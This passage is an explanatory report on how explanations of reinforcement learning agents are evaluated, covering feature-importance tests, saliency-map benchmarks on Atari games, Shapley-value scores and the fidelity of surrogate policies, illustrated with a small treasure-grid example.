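# How explanations of reinforcement learning agents are evaluated, and what the field still needs

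## What is being judged when an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent is evaluated?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state) and picks an action, and the environment returns a number (the reward) and a new state. Researchers have used the method to build agents that play Go and StarCraft, control robots and steer simulated cars. In most of these systems the rule for picking actions is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its many numerical parameters why the agent chose one action over another.

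Explainable reinforcement learning is a young field that tries to make reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies, nearly all published after 2017, the year the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI. Researchers have developed explanation methods faster than ways of judging them. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found no standard criteria for what counts as an explanation in this field or for how to evaluate one.

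### A grid with two treasures

A small example is enough to introduce the basic quantities and the main kinds of explanation.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | pit (−5) | |
| 2 | small treasure (+1) | start | | slippery | large treasure (+10) |
| 3 | | | | pit (−5) | |

The agent starts at B2 and moves one square at a time. Reaching a treasure or a pit ends the episode. From D2, one move in five ends in a pit, whichever direction the agent picks. The treasures and pits may be in different places in other episodes, so the state consists of their positions and the agent's position.

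The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually discounted so that the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by a factor γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward on the third move is multiplied by 0.81. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy from then on.

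At B2, moving left has a Q-value of 1, since the small treasure is in the adjacent cell. Going right takes the agent to D2 in two moves, and the third move brings +10 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. The Q-value is therefore 0.81 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), or 5.67. An agent that has learned the grid well goes right, and ends up in a pit in one episode out of five.

Someone watching might ask why the agent passed up a small but certain treasure one step away. One kind of answer is feature importance, which scores each part of the state by how much it influenced the action. For this move, the scores might be 0.7 for the position of the large treasure, 0.2 for the pits and 0.1 for the small treasure. When the state is an image, the scores are drawn over it as a heat map, known as a saliency map. One common way to compute them is to blur a patch of the image and measure how much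 the policy's output changes.

Reward decomposition addresses the same question in terms of the rewards the agent expects. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the designer writes the reward as a sum of named parts, which splits the Q-value into the same parts. Going right is worth +6.48 from the large treasure and −0.81 from the pits, while going left is worth +1 from the small treasure. The figures show the risk the agent accepts by going right. But the designer has to name the parts before training begins, so the method cannot explain an agent that somebody else has already trained.

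A policy summary is a short selection of states or clips that shows how the agent behaves overall. Amir and Amir's 2018 HIGHLIGHTS method ranks states by the gap between their best and worst Q-values, and also selects for variety. On the agent's route, the gap is 12 at D2, where a wrong step leads into a pit, 4.67 at B2 and 1.20 at C2, so a two-state summary would leave out C2. Milani and colleagues observed that such rankings favour extreme moments and do little to show how those moments are connected.

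A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable policy, often a decision tree, trained to imitate the original. Here it might check only whether there is a pit directly to the right, then move towards the middle row if there is and right if there isn't. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently. For example, the agent would have gone left if there had been a third pit in D2. The term also covers the consequences of an action the agent didn't take. For example, if the agent had gone left, the episode would have ended at once with a return of 1.

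These answers differ in scope. In an early survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) separated local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the whole policy. A saliency map for the move at B2 is local, while a policy summary is global, and a test that suits one may make no sense for the other.

### Faithful to the agent, useful to a person

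Explanations of reinforcement learning agents can be judged on faithfulness and usefulness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the agent's behaviour. Usefulness is how well it helps a person do something, such as predict the agent's next move, find a fault or decide whether to let the agent run. An explanation can describe the agent correctly and still not help the reader understand it.

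Suppose the large treasure was on the right-hand edge in every training episode, and the network learned only to go right and avoid pits. "The agent heads for the large treasure" would then be a false account of the network, but a reader could still use it to predict nearly every move as long as the treasure stayed on that side. If someone moved the treasure to the left-hand edge, the reader would expect the agent to go left, but it would go right.

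The reverse case, an accurate explanation that hardly anyone could use, is easier to construct. One example is a printout of every parameter of the network, together with the arithmetic that produced the move at B2. A decision tree with several thousand branches is not much better.

Milani and colleagues worried most about explanations that are plausible but not valid. Some methods learn to write explanations from examples of people explaining moves, so they give the reasons a person would have had. These explanations may raise trust in the agent without justifying it. Human judgement is not a reliable safeguard, because people tend to favour simple explanations, and *XRL-Bench* (2024) warned that relying too much on their judgement can reward persuasiveness. However, an unreadable explanation may pass a test that doesn't involve people.

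Bekkemoen found that authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, often for the same thing. It helps to reserve "fidelity" for the share of states in which a readable copy of a policy picks the same action as the original. Fidelity in this sense is weaker than faithfulness. The rule "always move right" has perfect fidelity on the three squares the agent crosses, but at C1 it leads into a pit that the original policy avoids. Even agreement on every square would not show how the network arrives at its choices. Milani and colleagues point out that when a method turns a network with memory into a small diagram of states and transitions, the agent acts as if it followed the diagram, but its internal workings are different.

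### Three levels of evaluation

Surveys of the field often borrow a scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Writing about machine learning in general, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want explanations because the formal statement of a task leaves something out. In the treasure grid, for example, an agent that falls into a pit one time in five is the best possible agent under the rewards. The owner of an expensive robot may disagree, and no score computed from those rewards would reveal the disagreement. An explanation might, and the scheme's three levels differ in how directly they test whether it does.

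Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing their real task. If the system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the evaluation measures how well doctors diagnose patients with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it important to compare the result with how much explanations written by people would have helped. In the grid example, an operator would use the explanation to decide whether to send the robot down the middle row. This kind of evaluation provides the strongest evidence available but is the most expensive to carry out. Experts may do a shortened version of the task to save time.

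Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people instead of the experts, and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the original. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might also see an explanation and a new state, then predict what the system will do (forward simulation) or say what would have to change for it to do something else (counterfactual simulation). On the grid, participants could see a new layout and say which way the agent will go, or what would have to change for it to turn left.

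Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. It scores an explanation with a proxy metric, such as the number of branches in a decision tree or the tree's fidelity to the original policy. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of explanation, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. The first condition is easy to skip, but shorter trees are a sensible target only if someone has shown that they help people.

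They considered it an open problem which proxies predict success on which real tasks. They imagined a large table, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, that researchers could use to work out what makes an explanation suit a task. They acknowledged that filling it would take a lot of work because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

The word "objective" also changes meaning from paper to paper. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) calls for objective measures, meaning criteria that do not depend on the user. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for scores of what participants observably do, rather than participants' ratings of their own confidence or understanding. The two proposals belong to different levels of the scheme,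 and evidence for one does not support the other.

### Why sequences of decisions are harder to test

Much of the work on testing explanations developed around classifiers, which sort one input at a time into categories. Their test data come with labels, so an experimenter can at least separate correct decisions from wrong ones and test whether an explanation helps people tell them apart. The squares of the grid have no labels giving the correct move. The agent receives only rewards, and as Bekkemoen noted, these need not follow every decision. The outcome of an episode doesn't establish whether a move was correct either. For example, going right at B2 is the better choice, but it ends in a pit one time in five.

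An action's effects also arrive late. The reason for going right at B2 lies three moves ahead and depends on what the agent does at C2 and D2. A feature-importance score for B2 treats the move like a label for a picture of the grid, so the score may be accurate and still omit the future that makes the move sensible. Bekkemoen concluded that neither feature importance nor readable copies of a policy can answer "why" questions about long-term consequences, and pointed readers who want such answers towards reward decomposition. Checking those answers also takes more work, because the experimenter has to let episodes run on, and run many of them where chance plays a part.

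The result also depends on where the test cases come from. People assemble a classifier's test set, but an agent's own actions determine which states it reaches. A competent agent that starts at B2 never reaches C1, so a test drawn from its own episodes will not include C1, and the rule "always move right" will pass without error. If the experimenter places the agent on C1, the rule fails. A researcher who wants to describe everyday behaviour might give very little weight to states the agent hardly ever reaches, while one who is looking for dangerous failures might give them a great deal. Their scores for the same explanation will therefore differ.

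It is not even obvious what the explanation should be about. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender that answers a tenth of all requests with the same song. Each choice is unremarkable on its own, so explaining single actions would miss the fault, while explaining the entire policy would hide it among everything the system does well. The paper proposes defining a behaviour as any function that turns a policy into a number, with a higher number meaning more of the behaviour. On the grid, this could be the probability that the agent turns away from a treasure right beside it. The paper does not build an explanation method on this definition, but the definition gives different methods the same thing to explain, which any fair comparison requires.

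According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, even recent evaluation frameworks are mainly suited to feature scores in static supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

### How much testing the field does

The most recent large count is in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers papers up to 2024. Of 238 papers squarely within the field, 55 (about 23 per cent) included a user study, and the same number compared their explanations with those of another method. Roughly three in four therefore did not test their explanations on people, and a similar share did not check whether they improved on existing methods.

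An earlier count by Milani and colleagues found almost the same proportion, with user studies in 12 of 49 papers. Saulières built his collection partly from earlier surveys, so it also covers the earlier years, and the similar proportions are not quite enough to show that nothing changed between the two counts. They do suggest that the low figure is not an accident of one author's selection. Puiutta and Veith were already complaining in 2020 that the field neglected the human side.

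Counting user studies also overstates the evidence from users, because the count includes weak studies. Milani and colleagues objected that some studies showed only that people believed an explanation was useful, and three years later Gyevnar and Towers found that studies still routinely relied on such ratings. Bekkemoen reported that most studies go no further than functionally grounded tests, and that the user studies follow no common design, which makes their results hard to compare.

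Attention is also uneven across the things being explained. Saulières counted 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of interaction. These figures add up to 279, so they are not shares of the 238. He suspects the influence of research on classifiers, where an explanation covers either one decision or the whole model. If he is right, the field inherited a tendency to overlook sequences of interaction, which set reinforcement learning apart from classification.

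He names four needs: comparisons between methods, better and more varied metrics, user studies, and interfaces through which people can use the explanations. Milani and colleagues had been more specific about comparisons, proposing two kinds of benchmark. The first would compare explanations of a single type in shared environments, at least some of them simple enough for the right answer to be known. The second would fix the task and allow explanations of any type, scoring them on criteria such as how well users can then predict what the system will do. They argued that both kinds need people in the loop. The treasure grid would be simple enough for the first kind, because a short decision tree can express its best policy. A tree-building method that produced a long or incorrect tree would clearly have failed.

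## How can feature-importance explanations be tested without asking people?

A feature-importance score is harder to check than a decision tree, which an experimenter can compare with the known best policy of a small grid. Knowing the best move in every state doesn't show how much the pits influenced a particular neural network. Computed tests therefore change the network's input and measure how the agent's choice changes. If an explanation ranks the position of the large treasure first, hiding or altering that position should affect the choice more than doing the same to a feature ranked last.

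### Masking and perturbing features

*XRL-Bench*, a collection of environments, explanation methods and scoring code from the games company NetEase, turns this idea into four measures and adds a fifth for stability. *XRL-Bench* calls the four "fidelity" measures, but in this report's terms they are attempts to measure faithfulness.

AIM and AUM rely on masking, which means overwriting features with a reference value, normally zero. They count how often the agent still picks the same action. With π(s) for the action the policy picks in state s:

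AIM(k) = share of states in which π(s with its k highest-ranked features set to 0) = π(s)

AUM(k) = share of states in which π(s with its k lowest-ranked features set to 0) = π(s)

A good ranking has a low AIM and a high AUM. PGI and PGU rely on small disturbances instead. The experimenter adds a little random noise to some features, leaves the rest alone, and records how far the network's output f moves on average:

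PGI(k) = average of |f(s) − f(s′)|, where s′ is s with noise on its k highest-ranked features

PGU(k) = the same average with noise on the k lowest-ranked features

Here PGI should be high and PGU low. The benchmark calculates all four measures over a range of values of k and reports the area under each curve, so nobody has to decide in advance how many features count as important.

The fifth measure, relative input stability (RIS), compares the scores e(s) for one state with the scores e(s′) for states close to it:

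RIS(s) = largest value, over nearby s′, of ‖(e(s) − e(s′)) / e(s)‖ ÷ max(‖(s − s′) / s‖, ε)

The numerator is the proportional change in the explanation, and the denominator is the proportional change in the state, with a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. A low RIS means that similar states get similar explanations. An explanation that gives the same scores in every state has a perfect RIS of zero, even if the scores are wrong.

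The arithmetic is easy to follow with a toy agent that reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and goes right if 2x₁ + x₂ is positive and left otherwise. The agent encounters only four states.

| State (x₁, x₂) | Action | Action with x₁ set to 0 | Action with x₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | right | right | right |
| (1, −1) | right | left | right |
| (−1, 1) | left | right | left |
| (−1, −1) | left | left | left |

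Masking x₁ preserves two of the four decisions, and masking x₂ preserves all four. With k = 1, an explanation that ranks x₁ first therefore has an AIM of 0.5 and an AUM of 1, and ranking x₂ first swaps these scores. Testing with noise also supports ranking x₁ first, because disturbing x₁ changes the sum twice as much as disturbing x₂ by the same amount.

However, neither number is zero in any of the four states. To fill in the last two columns, the experimenter has to compute the policy's output for inputs the agent has never encountered, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0). This is harmless for a formula this short, but a neural network may produce almost any output for unfamiliar inputs.

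Another agent goes right if x₁ × (x₂² − ½) is positive. In each of the four states, it takes the same action as the original agent, and x₁ alone determines the action. But setting x₂ to zero reverses all four decisions, while setting x₁ to zero reverses only two. Masking now makes x₂ look more important, only because of how the policy behaves on inputs it never receives. Noise produces the same wrong ranking because, near these states, the product changes four times as fast with x₂ as with x₁, even though a small disturbance of either leaves every action unchanged.

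### Opposite verdicts on Cart Pole

NetEase's researchers applied their measures in six games. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the state is a list of 4 numerical features. Lunar Lander has 8 such features, Flappy Bird has 12, and the company's own basketball game, Dunk City Dynasty, has 520. In Breakout and Pong, the state is the screen.

The researchers compared seven explanation methods. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. Perturbation saliency and SARFA change the inputs and measure the effect. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around a single state. Their own method, TabularSHAP, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees.

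TabularSHAP came first in seven of the eight masking comparisons on numerical states, though its AIM in the basketball game was only slightly better than TabularLIME's (0.214 against 0.215). In the eight comparisons with noise, TabularLIME came first four times, the gradient methods three times and TabularSHAP once. The gradient methods came first in every comparison on the two screen games, where the researchers tested neither TabularSHAP nor TabularLIME. Some of those wins mean little, because AUM in Pong ranged only from 0.148 to 0.169, and an agent choosing at random among the game's six actions would match the original agent about 0.167 of the time.

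The Cart Pole results deserve a closer look. Low figures are better for AIM, PGU and RIS, and high figures for AUM and PGI.

| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
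| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP is far ahead on the masking test but fails the most basic requirement of the perturbation test, because adding noise to the features it ranks highest changes the network's output less (0.452) than adding noise to the features it ranks lowest (0.522). TabularLIME does well on the perturbation test, but masking its top features preserves more decisions than masking its bottom ones. Someone who ran only one test would therefore recommend one method and reject the other, depending on which test they chose.

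The researchers blamed the noise test, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theory and gives imprecise results. But masking is also a perturbation, and usually a larger one. A more specific explanation is that TabularSHAP's trees learn only which action the agent takes, so they can reproduce its decisions without reproducing the numerical outputs behind them. AIM and AUM count decisions, while PGI and PGU measure outputs. If this is the reason, TabularSHAP has found the features that separate one action from the other but is a poor guide to the network itself. The method can still be useful, and NetEase's engineers have used it to trace a bug in a commercial game.

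There are other reasons to be cautious about the masking scores. In Cart Pole, zero means a centred cart or an upright, motionless pole, so masking a feature makes that part of the state look ideal instead of hiding it. The researchers also included their own method in the benchmark they designed. Because some methods produce both negative and positive scores, they ranked features by raw score and by absolute size, then kept whichever result was better. SARFA and perturbation saliency produce only positive scores, so both rankings are the same and these methods had one attempt while the others had two. A developer explaining a real agent would have to choose a ranking without knowing which would score better.

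### Saliency maps of Atari agents

When the state is a screen image, hiding features means choosing what to put in place of thousands of pixels at once. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five ways of making saliency maps on agents trained to play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. All five hide or blur parts of the screen.

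Some earlier tests used people as the standard. Saulières describes a study in which agents' saliency maps grew closer to human gaze during training, and other researchers compared a chess program's maps with the pieces that experts considered important. Huber and colleagues objected that the chess comparison measures agreement with human reasoning but does not show whether the map is faithful to the agent. They used two tests that involve only the network.

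A sanity check tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised it in 2018 for image classifiers. The experimenter replaces the output layer's learned weights with random numbers and makes a new map, then repeats this one layer at a time until the whole network is random. If the map still looks much the same at the end, it cannot reflect anything the network learned and may only be tracing edges in the picture.

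Huber and colleagues ran this check on 1,000 states from each game and measured the similarity between the old and new maps in three ways. Most methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity, a blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues had proposed for Atari agents, did not. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the choice of action. They traced the weakness to the formula, which combines the changes in the outputs for every action. When they counted only the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the weights. LIME's maps also stayed similar by one of the three measures, but this is probably harmless, because LIME divides the screen into patches before scoring them and the edges of the patches don't depend on the weights.

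A method that passes the check may still produce poor maps, so Huber and colleagues also computed an insertion curve. The experimenter starts with a screen fully covered by black or random pixels and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen, beginning with those the map marks as most relevant. After each step, the experimenter records the network's output for the action it originally chose. If the map marks the right pixels, the output recovers early and the area under the curve is large. Huber and colleagues decided against the reverse procedure, deleting pixels step by step, because it is too similar to the way these methods make their maps.

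They recorded the advantage as well as the Q-value, because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. The advantage is the action's Q-value minus the value of the state. At B2 in the treasure grid, the state is worth 5.67 to an agent that goes right, so going left has an advantage of 1 − 5.67 = −4.67 and going right has an advantage of 0.

Each map had four scores, and they conflicted. In Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity, which slides a black square across the screen, scored 3.08 on Q-values when the test covered the screen with black pixels, the best result of any method. With random pixels it scored 0.54, lower than maps made of random numbers (0.85). After the researchers switched to a grey square, its score with random pixels rose to 2.98, but its score with black pixels fell to roughly that of the random maps. A method's score therefore depends largely on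 whether it hides pixels in the same way as the test.

The choice of output mattered just as much. Occlusion Sensitivity was among the best methods for Q-values. SARFA, which isolates effects specific to the chosen action, had the best advantage scores in three of the four games when the covering was black. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the on-screen score, while all the other methods regularly did. That score is a good indicator of how the game is going but a poor guide to the next move. No method did well on all four versions, even though Huber and colleagues had searched 4,918 parameter settings for ones that scored well on the insertion curve.

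### Changing the game

Black squares and blurred patches alter only the image, so the network receives screens that no game would produce. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the game itself using Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter alter the objects and the score directly and then draws the screen to match. They began by collecting conclusions that researchers had drawn from saliency maps, so that they could test them.

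A survey of 90 papers found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about how an agent behaves, and they made 46 claims based on the maps. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. The papers gave further evidence for only 3 of the claims, and in one case that evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims were unfalsifiable. One was that the agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would count against that.

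Atrey and colleagues recommended stating such claims in a fixed form that names the salient objects, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and the behaviour this leads to. They put three hypotheses in this form and tested each with three kinds of saliency map.

The best-known hypothesis is that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents sometimes clear a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and the saliency map is bright around the tunnel. If the hypothesis is right, a tunnel in a different place should be just as bright. The researchers reflected the wall so that the tunnel appeared on the other side, and in another version reflected the ball and paddle as well. The bright pattern did not carry over in either version. When they slid the wall sideways, the tunnel became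 less salient to the left and more salient to the right. Saliency depended on location at least as much as on the tunnel.

The other two experiments used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The saliency map often marked the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, typically because it died earlier, but the score's brightness over time stayed almost the same as usual. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were between 0.041 and 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The map correctly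 marked the score as relevant, but its brightness gave little indication of how the agent used the score or how much damage a given change would do.

The last experiment tested the researchers' impression that enemies looked brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player, as would be expected if the agent had learned to avoid them. Measurements over 1,000 frames mostly failed to confirm this. Saliency fell with distance for one of the five enemies (a correlation of −0.275), but when the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations shrank to nearly zero (between −0.063 and 0.039).

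Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be used to explore an agent's behaviour and form hypotheses, but cannot establish an explanation on their own. They tested only two games and one training algorithm, which is a narrow basis for that conclusion. Their experiments also test the interpretation of the map more than the map itself. If a network reacts to tunnels only on the right-hand side, a map that fades when the tunnel moves is faithful to the network, and the mistake is to infer that the agent aims at tunnels. An insertion curve computed on the original frames could not have exposed this mistake, because the pixels around the tunnel may well have influenced the network in those frames.

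In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) built several of these precautions into a procedure. They add up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or the paddle, and compare agents that differ in one respect, such as the reward. They also track the totals through training on a fixed set of frames, so any change must come from the network. Then they repeat the analysis with other saliency methods and look for matching differences in behaviour. In Breakout, for instance, they changed the colour of the bricks to see whether agents with different attention profiles also differed in robustness. They found that the training algorithm shaped what agents attended to and that the profiles corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. But they agree with Atrey and colleagues that a profile alone cannot show that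 the policy uses a feature.

None of these experiments compares a map with the correct answer, because nobody knows the correct answer for a trained network. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) aims to provide a complex system where the correct answer is known. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software that supports gradient-based explanation methods, and their version matches the reference emulator's memory and screen exactly in all 64 supported games. Since the console's specification fixes which part of the machine produces which pixel, a researcher could check an explanation against it. Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this on the path from the joystick to the screen, but they have not yet scored the standard methods. A method that succeeds on the console might still fail on a neural network, but failure on the console would be a strong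 reason to doubt the method.

### What an importance score should explain

The difference between Q-values and advantages in the Atari tests raises a more basic question, namely what quantity an importance score is supposed to explain. The most careful answers come from work on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. The participants join one at a time, each gets credit for whatever the total gains on their arrival, and the Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders of arrival. With n features as the participants, the score of feature i is

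φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over all sets C of features that do not include i, and v(C) is the result when only the features in C are available. No other rule satisfies four conditions of fairness, among them that the scores add up to the total and that a feature which never makes a difference scores zero.

The formula does not specify what v should measure. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action. Outcome is the agent's expected return if it must act in this state without some of the features. Prediction is an estimate of the return by someone who lacks those features, while the agent acts with full information.

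Their example is a car that follows road signs. The sign at one junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the next points left and shows 2 miles. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and arrival adds 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the next. For the right turn at the first junction, direction and distance each get a behaviour score of 0.25, because either one alone raises the probability of that turn from 0.5 to 1. Their outcome scores are zero, because the left turn leads to a route of the same length. Their prediction scores are −0.25 each, because the sign lowers the estimated return from the average of 8.5 to 8. The correct score for the same feature can therefore be 0.25, 0 or −0.25, depending on whether it measures the feature's effect on behaviour, outcome or prediction.

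Confusing these quantities can hide which features matter. Suppose an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, and has to block a line of two. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero in every position and all the prediction scores are zero. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, which create the threat. Several earlier papers computed Shapley values for an agent's value function, its estimate of future return. Beechey and colleagues argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that such scores explain the estimate but not how the agent acts or performs.

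Like masking, Shapley values require an assumption about what the agent does when it lacks a feature. Beechey and colleagues reject fixed placeholders such as zero, because the agent hasn't learned in training that zero means "unknown". Instead, they average the policy over the states the agent visits that match the known features. Suppose the toy agent visits its four states equally often. At (1, 1), the probability of going right is 0.5 for an observer who knows neither number, 1 for one who knows x₁, and 0.5 for one who knows only x₂. So x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores zero. The agent that goes right when x₁ × (x₂² − ½) is positive gets the same scores, because the calculation uses only those four states. This avoids the misleading result of the masking test.

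But this approach can give credit to a feature the policy never uses. The car steers by direction alone, yet distance gets half the credit because the direction can be inferred from the distance on this route. An alternative is to fill in the missing feature independently of the known one. Distance then scores zero, but the calculation may query the policy about signs that don't exist on the route, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer to use only real states, even though unused features can then get credit, and they stress that users need to know which assumption the scores depend on.

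The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the scores. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, they could compute the exact scores, and the mean squared error of their estimates fell below 0.01. Training also stabilized in a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but they had no exact scores to compare with the estimates. They point out that a low training error there shows only that one network has learned to explain the approximations of another. They regard user studies as the essential next step.

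Readers can also misinterpret Shapley values that are exactly right. In a 2023 taxi example, Beechey and colleagues swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates and based their interpretation on only some of the feature combinations, which they later corrected. They warn that the scores don't reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, so a reader who forms a hypothesis from them still has to test it.

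### When the tests disagree

Conflicts like the one in Cart Pole can also arise in other settings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three common measures from general machine learning. The first is how far a model's confidence drops when the experimenter deletes the important features, the second is how far it drops when only those features remain, and the third is how well the importance scores predict the effect of a disturbance. The paper shows that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

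Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which reactions count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In Cart Pole, the masking and noise tests differ in the first two. On this view, requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle these choices, and whoever runs the test has to justify them by the explanation's purpose. An engineer who fears that a sensor will fail and report zero has a good reason to mask with zero, because the unfamiliar inputs this creates are the ones the agent would receive if the sensor failed. If the concern is a slightly inaccurate sensor, noise of a realistic size is the better test. Neither test would support a claim that the agent aims at tunnels, which has to be tested by moving the tunnel.

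Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when the tests are designed differently. If two tests both cover pixels in black, an explanation method that also uses black squares may pass both for that reason alone. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure that checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and methods designed to have this property pass it trivially. A result that holds both under masking and after a change to the game is much harder to dismiss as an artefact.

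Most of these tests also examine one decision at a time, so they miss delayed effects. The exceptions are the outcome scores of Beechey and colleagues and the Amidar experiment, in which Atrey and colleagues let the game run on for 1,000 steps and measured the reward.

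## How closely does a readable copy of a policy match the original?

Unlike a saliency map, a surrogate policy can act in the environment, so an experimenter can test how well it performs. It is also easy to compare its actions with the original policy's. But these two tests can give very different results, and neither measures whether people can read the copy.

### Learning a copy from the agent's decisions

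The simplest way to copy a policy is to treat its decisions as labelled data. A researcher runs the original policy, records each state and the chosen action, and trains a readable model to predict the action from the state. For a decision tree, a standard algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the recorded actions, such as whether a lunar lander is falling faster than a certain speed. It splits the data by the answer and repeats the search in each part.

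A copy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car. They then searched for a program that behaved as much like the network as possible, making small changes to programs written in a purpose-built language. A set of logical rules can serve as a copy too, and researchers can turn a prose explanation into rules and test those.

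Whatever form the copy takes, the usual score is its fidelity:

fidelity = (1 / |S|) × Σ 1[π_copy(s) = π(s)]

Here S is the set of test states, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every state has the same weight, and the experimenter chooses the states.

### How a 98 per cent match can end in a pit

Suppose the treasure grid has no slippery squares and is much longer, so that the agent needs 50 moves to reach the large treasure. A copy chooses the same action as the original in 49 of the 50 states along the way, but in the remaining state, which is beside a pit, it steps into the pit. Its fidelity is 98 per cent, yet every episode ends with a reward of −5 instead of +10.

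Another copy disagrees with the original in ten of the 50 states, so its fidelity is 80 per cent, but it always reaches the treasure. In those ten states it only goes round the other side of an empty square, which takes no longer. The choice of test states can make fidelity even more misleading. If the experimenter adds 450 states from open stretches where the first copy makes no mistakes, that copy's fidelity rises to 99.8 per cent, although it still ends up in the pit every time.

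One mistake can also lead to more, because it may put the copy in a state that the original never visits and that the training data therefore don't cover. DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this problem. The researcher runs the copy, records the states it reaches, looks up what the original would do in each, adds these examples to the data and trains the copy again. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared DAgger with training only on the original's own episodes. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, the copies trained with DAgger collected more reward.

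### Counting what a mistake costs

Weighting all disagreements equally remains a problem even when each copy is tested on the states it reaches itself. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) constructed a task in which ranking two copies by their share of disagreements puts them in the wrong order. One copy, which always goes left, disagrees with the original in a smaller share of states as episodes get longer, but it never earns anything. The other, which always goes right, disagrees in a substantial share of states however long the episode is, yet falls less than one point short of the maximum return, which is 300 for a 300-step episode.

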